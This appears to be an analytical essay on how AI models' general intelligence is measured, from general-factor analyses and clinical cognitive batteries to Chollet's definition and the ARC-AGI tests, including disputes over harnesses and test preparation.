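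Companies also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at. A company that prepares its models for all the well-known tests will raise all of those scores relative to companies that don't. That alone would produce a general factor, which would reflect effort spent on benchmarks.

These explanations can all be partly right, and a single table of scores can't separate them. Several kinds of study could:

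| Possible source | A study that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Compare models trained with equal compute and see how much of the factor remains |
| Shared training data | Train otherwise identical models on different collections of text |
| Release date | Compare models from the same few months, with the spread of ability matched across periods |
| Similar benchmarks | Add tests of memory, spatial ability and other neglected abilities |
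| Preparing for known tests | Repeat the analysis with new, private questions on the same subjects |
| A common mechanism | Change one ability or one part of a single model and measure which other scores move |

The last of these is an experiment that psychologists can rarely perform on people. Researchers can train a model on mathematics alone and check whether its reading improves, or disable part of its network and see whether all its scores fall together. If many different interventions moved the scores as a group, that would be much stronger evidence for a common mechanism than any correlation. In their 2023 study, Burnell and colleagues linked instruction tuning to better reasoning and worse next-word prediction, which suggests that at least some abilities can move in opposite directions.

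### Why a strong factor does not identify AGI

Like an IQ, a model's score on the general factor is relative to the sample. On Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scores 100. It scores 100 only because it came top of the 19 models with complete scores. Adding a stronger model to the sample would lower o1-preview's score without any change in o1-preview itself.

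The factor can also be strong when all the models are weak. Half of the models that Ilić and Gignac analysed had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, which was small even in 2024, and the average score across the tests was 49%. The factor still explained 66% of the variance. Some of these models were better than others across the tests, so a total score was a sensible way to rank them on tests like these.

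Abilities that every model lacks have no effect on the general factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories under *A Definition of AGI*. If every model in a sample scored zero, the memory test would have no variance and so could not correlate with other tests. Researchers would have to drop it from the analysis, and the general factor would look just as strong.

A weaker factor would not count against AGI either, because systems that could all do everything an educated adult can might show no general factor, just as equally able people would show no g. Krakauer instead takes the factor's decline as a sign that AI is moving towards something other than AGI. He writes that the claim that a model is approaching AGI should be about how the correlations between benchmarks change over time.

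## Results from cognitive tests given to AI models

The benchmarks used to find a general factor across AI models rarely test memory, attention or the ability to change strategy. Psychologists have short, controlled tasks for each, and several teams have given these tasks to AI models.

Testing computers on intelligence test problems is almost as old as AI. In 1963, Thomas Evans had a program that solved geometric analogies, and Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky had one that continued series of letters. Both projects aimed partly to explain how people solve such puzzles. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted about 30 programs of this kind, half of them from 2011 or later (*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, 2017). Very few could handle more than one type of test, since a programmer can build much of the solution to one type of puzzle into the software.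 In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe used a deliberately unintelligent program to show how easily a machine could pass an intelligence test. They credited it with the average score from guessing on question types it couldn't handle (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, 2012). Language models made these tests more interesting because one model can attempt nearly a whole battery of tests without special programming.

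### The Wechsler scales and a harder successor

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard clinical test. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers against norms for people aged 25 to 29. Most models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and the 99.5th for working memory. Of the six models that could process images, five scored below the first percentile for perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 10th. The team could not calculate a full IQ because it found no faithful way to give the models the speed tests.

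The working memory scores are less impressive than they look. A person who hears a string of digits must remember it to repeat it, but the models could still see the digits in the prompt, so their task was closer to copying. Some models also lost marks for reasons unrelated to memory. The psychologists had kept the instruction to listen, and one model responded that a text-based assistant cannot hear.

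The evidence for a weakness with pictures was more convincing. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reported similar problems in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using clinical tests of vision. All three models date from 2024, and later ones have improved greatly.

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tracked that improvement with 428 new questions, many of them harder than the Wechsler ones. Digit strings, for instance, ran to as many as 1,600 items, compared with a maximum of nine for people. These are some of the results for three Google models:

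| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string of digits | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Balance a scale described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balance a scale shown in a picture | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Complete a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The paper concludes that the models' ability to make sense of a visual scene has largely stagnated, and suggests that their architecture may be the cause. The table gives little support for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on the scales in words and in pictures, and it scored 27 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash at finding missing parts. Some weakness may remain, but the missing-parts test has only 49 pictures, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 80% runs from 65% to 90%. The new questions also have no human norms,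 so the percentile of that score among people is unknown.

### A card-sorting test from start to finish

Haznitrama and colleagues found one strong factor behind scores on ten common benchmarks and wanted tests of more basic abilities. In March 2026 they published NeuroCognition, which adapts three tests that psychologists use to assess specific abilities in patients and healthy people: matrix puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven people also took the search and card tests, and nine took a text version of the matrix puzzles.

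In the card test, the player matches a card to one of four others by a hidden rule. The instructions explain that the cards differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols, and that the player must work out which of these matters. In one example from the text version, the card has two red triangles and the options are:

1. two green triangles
2. four yellow squares
3. three blue stars
4. one red circle

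Suppose the rule is colour. If the model picks option 1, which matches the card in number and shape, it is told only that the answer is incorrect, which rules out both number and shape. The model then tries again with the same card and should pick option 4, the only other red card. A new card follows, and the model should keep matching by colour. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Matching by colour soon produces an error, and the model has to look for the new rule. The easy version ends after six rules or 64 answers.

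The score for each rule is five divided by the number of answers the model needed, so seven answers give 5/7, or 0.71. An unfinished rule scores zero. The final score is the average over the six rules. Even a model that reasons perfectly usually scores below 1, because it normally discovers a new rule by giving a wrong answer. Haznitrama and colleagues also count how often a model returns to a rule that the feedback has already excluded, and how often it makes errors after three correct answers in a row under the right rule.

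GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the easy text version and made neither kind of error. People scored 0.82 when they had to remember the earlier cards and 0.86 when they could see the full history, as the models always could. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large Chinese open model, scored 0.23. After three correct answers in a row, 77% of its further answers under that rule were wrong.

Qwen3-VL clearly failed the test under controlled conditions, with only 24% of its answers correct, about what random choice among four cards would give. It may have been inflexible or may not have understood the task. GPT-5's success shows that it can find and follow a changing rule, but not that it does so by the process people use. Haznitrama and colleagues say that even human-level scores on all three tests would not show that a model thinks like a person.

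### What ordinary benchmarks missed

Qwen3-VL's trouble with the card test was hard to predict from ordinary benchmarks. The model scored 94% on a benchmark of how well models cope with a change of task, close to GPT-5's 96%. Across all ten models, scores on that benchmark correlated at only 0.24 with scores on the hard text version of the card test.

Qwen3-VL had the best score of the models on matrix puzzles in pictures, solving 49%, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. People averaged 81% in an earlier study. Models' total scores on NeuroCognition had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so most of the new information is in the scores on the separate tests.

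The comparison with people reversed when the matrices consisted of letters and symbols instead of shapes. GPT-5 got 54% of the multiple-choice questions right, and the nine people got 43%. Switching off step-by-step reasoning raised scores on these questions among the four models that could run without it, possibly because long reasoning gave the models more chances to be misled by wrong options.

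The search test showed the largest difference between words and pictures. In the hard version, 12 boxes hide two kinds of token, and each kind turns up once in every box. The player should avoid reopening a box that was just empty, or looking for a token where it has already been. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced in proportion to avoidable errors:

| Hard version, with earlier moves available | Text | Picture only | Picture with written feedback |
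|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | below 0.01 | 0.27 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the search, while models struggle to use information they already have. There is good evidence for the claim about people, whose average score across all versions rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The claim about models is less convincing, because written feedback raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, which suggests that it had trouble reading the picture. In the picture-only version, about 127 of Claude Sonnet 4's 144 guesses named a place with no box or contained no readable answer. A person who couldn't see the boxes properly would also fail, however good their working memory was.

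The models' performance was also erratic. On the easy picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did.

### The same effects with different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 mostly smaller models, with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The battery has 13 laboratory tasks in text form, covering working memory, control of attention, memory for events, reasoning about other minds, and metacognition. The human data used for comparison came from earlier studies.

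In cognitive tests, AI models often show the same effects as people but make different errors. In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the player says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. After G and V, another G is a match. Both people and models were more likely to report a false match when the letter had appeared recently, but not exactly two places earlier. But the models also reported false matches for 33% of the other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who looked only at the effect of the misleading letters could conclude that the models worked like people, and overlook that many could hardly do the task.

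The Stroop task, in which the player must report a colour label and ignore a conflicting colour word, gave a similar result. Conflict raised people's error rate by 5 percentage points and the models' by 37. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the increase was only 4 points larger than in people, a difference that could be due to chance. These larger models' excess of false matches in the 2-back task didn't shrink. It was 35 points, with a wide interval of 10 to 64 because there were so few models.

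Some results look better than human in one respect and worse in another. The models repeated 75% of nine-digit strings correctly, compared with 33% for people, but reversed only 61% of three-digit strings, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed in the models' context, so forgetting can't explain the errors. On a memory test with a list of 16 words, people recalled about seven on the first attempt and improved by 1.5 words per round. The models, which still had the list in context, recalled 13.5 words on the first attempt and didn't improve, so their scores don't measure how fast they learn.

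### Whether the human grouping of abilities reappears

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the tasks group together in models as they do in people. In 345 people who had taken five of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.16 higher between tasks from the same group, such as two tests of working memory, than between tasks from different groups. Across the models, the average correlation was 0.02 lower between tasks from the same group than between tasks from different groups. Digit span and the 2-back task, which both test working memory, correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models.

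The human grouping did not reappear in the models, but the data can't rule it out. The difference between people and models was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.37. In a second group of 409 people, who had taken three other tests, the result depended on how the researchers scored one of those tests.

Hou and colleagues also tried to predict each model family's score on a task from its other scores. Adding the scores on tasks from the same psychological group reduced the prediction error by 3%, but about 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well. In simulations where the groups were as distinct as they are in people, the psychological grouping beat at least 95% of the random ones in 97 of 100 runs, so the test would probably have detected groups that distinct in the models.

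One broad component explained 39% of the variance in the models' scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. A second component was unstable. In most studies of common benchmarks, the share explained was much larger, at 62% or more. This difference supports the suspicion that a general factor looks stronger when the benchmarks resemble one another, although the studies also tested different models. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the lower share, since 12 of the 13 tasks had reliabilities of at least 0.87.

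### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two measures of how well a model judges its own answers. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers, and sensitivity is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust.

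*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) measured sensitivity in 20 models with 524 questions. In one question, the model chooses the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100. It then keeps or withdraws its answer and decides whether to bet on it. The main measure is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +40 points.

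Cacioli registered the plans for five of the six tasks before collecting data. On those five, eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by at least 15 points on average. Five others, including four Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers, even though all its answers on four of the tasks were correct. These categories are rough, since moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify about half the models.

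The clearest failure was on six deliberately misleading questions about made-up words. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. An ordinary accuracy score would include the six errors but not the fact that the models gave no sign of doubt.

Accuracy and sensitivity were nearly unrelated overall (correlation 0.16), although Cacioli reports that the ranking by sensitivity was largely the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. GLM-5, for example, came first for accuracy and ninth for sensitivity. Accurate models' sensitivity scores also depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first for sensitivity with an average of +39 points, helped by +93 on a task about comparing quantities, where it got only two of 88 questions wrong. Without that task, its average would be +26.

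In the sixth, exploratory task, models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to adjust their strategy to question difficulty. But because a hint earned at most half credit, answering directly was the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%. Sonnet scored 91% on this task, so its strategy was probably sound for most questions.

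The models in CogBattery had weaker sensitivity than people. Hou and colleagues measured sensitivity as how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. People scored 0.71 and the models scored 0.57. For 41 models, they could also calculate the score from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which gave 0.76. These probabilities thus contained useful information about the models' errors that their stated confidence did not reflect well.

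Models' bets were a poor substitute for stated confidence. In CogBattery, 37 of the 54 models always chose the same wager. When the researchers labelled the two wagers A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models tested this way chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Much of the models' apparent caution or boldness was therefore a preference for a label. Cacioli acknowledges that a model's choice to keep or withdraw an answer may also reflect a style of responding. Swapping labels would be an easy way to test this.

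### Awareness of self, others and surroundings

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 14,381 questions on 15 functions in four areas: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The tasks include listing which facts were needed to solve a problem, working out what one character thinks another believes, judging whether a guest's behaviour is polite in a given country, and planning how to rearrange blocks. Li and colleagues use awareness as a practical stand-in for consciousness, but these tasks measure performance and cannot show whether a model experiences anything.

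Eighteen models answered the full set of questions, and 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers answered 153 of them. On that smaller set, the best model scored 66.8 out of 100, level with the engineers at 66.7. The doctoral students scored 65.8, the high-school students 62.7 and the median model 57.9. Even the lowest-scoring group of people was ahead of the median model by 18% in metacognition and 51% in self-awareness.

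The gap in self-awareness is quite uncertain, because Li and colleagues measured only one of its four functions in all three groups, the ability to recognize which questions one can answer. They didn't test people on two of the others, because the questions didn't suit people, and they set people's score on the remaining one at 100% after a pilot test.

Other parts of the benchmark are hard to interpret as measures of ability. To measure the stability of a model's self-image, Li and colleagues ask it questions, such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is, ten times and score how consistent the answers are. A model has no favourite flavour, so varying answers are hardly a defect. Part of the metacognition score comes from a questionnaire in which models rate their own thinking, so that part depends on how a model describes itself.

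### Where the batteries disagree

The batteries gave conflicting results for some of the same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on AwarenessBench and was the only model above 50 on every function, but in Cacioli's battery it kept almost every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 came second on AwarenessBench but withdrew nearly every answer in Cacioli's battery. Much of the conflict is probably due to the choice of measure. AwarenessBench scores confidence by calibration, which a model can achieve without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Cacioli's battery measures sensitivity, which is that ability. A claim that a model has good metacognition is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers specify which of the two they tested.

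Results on visual reasoning conflict too. Gemini 3 Pro solved 40% of the picture matrices in NeuroCognition, while the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 80% of the patterns in the follow-up to the Wechsler study. The puzzles came from different sources, and one test had eight answer options while the other had five, so neither figure is a general measure of visual reasoning.

The leading models of 2024 scored near the top of the human range on the Wechsler working memory tests, but many models in CogBattery failed to reverse three visible digits. Model size explains most of this difference. NeuroCognition and the Wechsler follow-up both found that leading models do well when a task is in text and its history is visible.

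Many of the weaknesses belong to models that companies have since replaced:

| Battery | Most recent models tested | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wechsler subtests (2024) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Published norms |
| Wechsler follow-up | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| NeuroCognition | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 11 people |
| Metacognitive Monitoring Battery | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
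| CogBattery | 54 open-weight models | Earlier studies |
| AwarenessBench | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 people |

None of the batteries includes GPT-6 Astra. The very low scores on picture tasks from 2024 are out of date, and the large Stroop effect in CogBattery had already nearly disappeared in the larger models tested. NeuroCognition's picture-only search results need repeating on newer models before anyone treats them as a limit of current AI.

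Poor sensitivity to errors is the weakness that increasing model size alone is least likely to fix. On Cacioli's calibration task, the difference in withdrawal rates rose from 17 points in the smallest GPT-5.4 model to 28 in the largest. It stayed at about 17 or 18 points across three sizes of Google's Gemma, and fell from 30 to 11 points as the Qwen models got larger.

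## Tests of how efficiently a system learns something new

Card-sorting tests and the Wechsler scales are decades old, and language models train on text that describes them, so a good score may come partly from preparation. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed his definition of intelligence to address this problem, and the ARC-AGI tests are based on that definition.

### Skill that developers can buy

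In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by writing human knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. His extreme example is a table that stores good moves for a vast number of game situations and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would fail in a situation unlike those it had stored.

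Skill is better evidence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with an ability that would also have served for learning other things. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified notation:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

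Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Prior knowledge is the relevant information it starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training.

Generalization difficulty is how much the test cases differ from the training cases. Chollet defines it as the share of the shortest program for the test cases that is missing from the shortest program for the training cases. If nothing is missing, the difficulty is zero. The task then adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence, however well the system performs, which is why the giant table gets almost no credit.

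Suppose two systems reach the same skill level, 0.8, at an unfamiliar card game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs 0.3 units of experience and scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 3.9 units and scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1. On this measure, the first system is ten times as intelligent as the second.

Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's measure exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on shortest programs. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet ties his measure to tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is broad but specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence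 on the grounds that human intelligence is specialized. Chollet instead concludes that researchers should measure a humanlike form of general intelligence and state that they are doing so.

### Core knowledge

Chollet's definition is close to what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. To test it fairly, he needed tasks for which people and machines could start with the same prior knowledge. He took the list from developmental psychology, where Elizabeth Spelke and others have proposed that infants have a few systems of "core knowledge":

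- **Objects** hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents** have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Small numbers** can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space** has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

An ARC puzzle should require no other knowledge, so it contains no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. Psychologists have not settled the exact list, as Chollet acknowledges, but the tests require only knowledge that every adult has, whether or not it is innate.

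The comparison is less reliable on the machine's side. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. A language model starts with far more than core knowledge and may have been trained on similar puzzles. An ARC score measures the skill in the formula's numerator, but much of the denominator is unknown.

### A grid puzzle, step by step

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two or more example pairs, usually about three, that show a grid before and after some change. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten possible colours, which language models usually receive as digits. Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones, in which 0 is an empty cell:

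```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

2 0 0   0 0 0    4 0 0   0 0 0    0 5 3   ? ? ?
0 0 3 → 0 0 0    0 1 0 → 4 0 0    2 5 0 → ? ? ?
0 0 0   2 0 3    1 0 0   1 1 0    0 0 0   ? ? ?
```

In the first example, both coloured cells move to the bottom row. Either every coloured cell goes to the bottom row, or coloured cells fall until something stops them. The second example rules out the first possibility, because the 4 comes to rest on top of the 1. In the test grid, the 2 and the 3 therefore fall to the bottom, and the two 5s drop by one row and stay stacked. The answer, from top to bottom, is 0 0 0, then 0 5 0, then 2 5 3. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right.

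The rule is easy for anyone who knows that objects fall and cannot pass through one another. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing this one doesn't help. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Computers did much worse on these puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet said that language models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the scores came from puzzles that were not public.

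ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. Chollet and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% inside a harness that made it check and refine its answers, at $31 per puzzle.

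This test too was nearly saturated by the end of 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results of 4 December, when four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on private puzzles, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. They might press a key, notice that one block moves, run it into other objects, and discover that touching a certain shape opens a path. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

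The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers kept the games new and fair. They rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the contest. The hidden games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games because at least two of the ten finished every level of each game. A typical person might not finish them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of finishers is even. If only five of the ten finish, the baseline is therefore the third-best result out of ten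 people.

A model's score on a level is the ratio of the human baseline to the model's number of actions, squared. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%, and if it needs 100 it gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but a game's total cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

Suppose such a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. A model that completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and gets no further scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. A model can therefore make a good deal of progress and still score low. A score of 100% means it was about as efficient as the people who succeeded. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average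 human tester scored 48%.

The number of actions is close to what Chollet means by experience, since every action reveals something about the game. But the score leaves out the computation a model does between actions and everything it learned before the test.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best result among four leading models. The official harness gave the model an instruction to win the game but no tools, and carried its written replies forward to later turns. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, which The Decoder described as quadrupling the record.

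OpenAI objected that the harness lowered Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retained the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, so this didn't show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

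ARC Prize has since published results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. These are the main results:

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, no tools | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, no tools | 7.8% |
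| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | Official, no tools | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | OpenAI's, with reasoning retained and compaction | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

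The November scores are the ones that Faisal gives.

The contest for independent developers is separate and requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track on 4 December with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, it requires 100%.

### Evidence of real adaptation

The best argument that these scores reflect learning during the test is that the games were hidden, so nobody can memorize them, according to ARC Prize. The best model's score rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, even with only its own notes to rely on. Software tailored to particular games could not have produced this rise, because ARC Prize runs its own generic harness.

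A system that plays efficiently also can't be searching blindly. In an early trial of the format in 2025, the winning program scored 12.58% by trying as many actions as it could. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play.

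A few months earlier, models had needed an external harness to work like this. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Claude models using the harness scored 99% on the public games, partly because the team used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Astra used a similar method without being told to, which is a real change in the model, regardless of where it learned the method.

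Signs of adaptation also appear outside ARC. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the training data could have included a great deal about the first game.

### Evidence of preparation

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that developers had prepared their models for its first two tests, perhaps without intending to. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still paired 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. The foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

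Developers can still prepare in this way when the test puzzles are kept secret. They can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, few of the rules in the hidden set will be entirely new. In Chollet's terms, this practice lowers the test's generalization difficulty while raising the score.

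The same method would work for ARC-AGI-3, because a computer can generate games and check whether a player has won. The foundation foresaw this and said it would try to discount such gains on its official leaderboard. But it can control only the harness, not what companies train on. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much Astra or Fable had trained on similar games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that combines learning during the test with preparation beforehand. The system, built on a Chinese open model, scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboards for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. In each new game, it tests guesses with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It isn't trained on the test games, so it learns whatever it knows about a particular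 game by playing. But Frieder built the whole system for these two tests, and some versions used a model trained further on recordings of the system at work. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices rather than a single breakthrough.

Very small programs raise a different doubt, which is whether ARC measures breadth. Chollet and colleagues describe a 76,000-parameter network that has no pretraining, trains on one puzzle at a time, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got 44% with a small network trained only on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. These programs learn from very little data, which is what Chollet wanted to encourage, and Vakde argues that ARC is not yet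 saturated as a test of that. But they can't hold a conversation or write an email, so a system can get a respectable ARC score with almost no generality.

The low action counts on hidden games are hard to explain without learning during play. Practice on similar games may still account for much of how fast the scores rose, and only the companies know how much their systems practiced. Some practice wouldn't make the comparison with people meaningless, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games for years, but it does mean the scores support a narrower conclusion. They show that leading systems can now learn this kind of game as efficiently as people who succeed at it, but not that the systems would be as quick with a kind of task nobody had prepared them for.

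*PotARCin* (2026) varies ARC-AGI-1 tasks after a model has solved them, to test whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. A person who understood the rule in the falling-blocks task could also say which of several grids broke it, or draw a new example.

### Whether the score belongs to the model

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, 70.3% and 100%, come from the same model. OpenAI says they differ because benchmark scores usually reflect the settings, prompts and harness as well as the model. Chollet largely agreed. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

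The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The software contained the researchers' own insight into certain kinds of game, which didn't help with other kinds.

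The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about games. It lets a model remember its earlier reasoning, as every human tester could. A person who forgot all their reasoning after each move and had only a few notes would also play badly, and their score would be a poor measure of how well they learn. The Provider Adapter therefore seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people.

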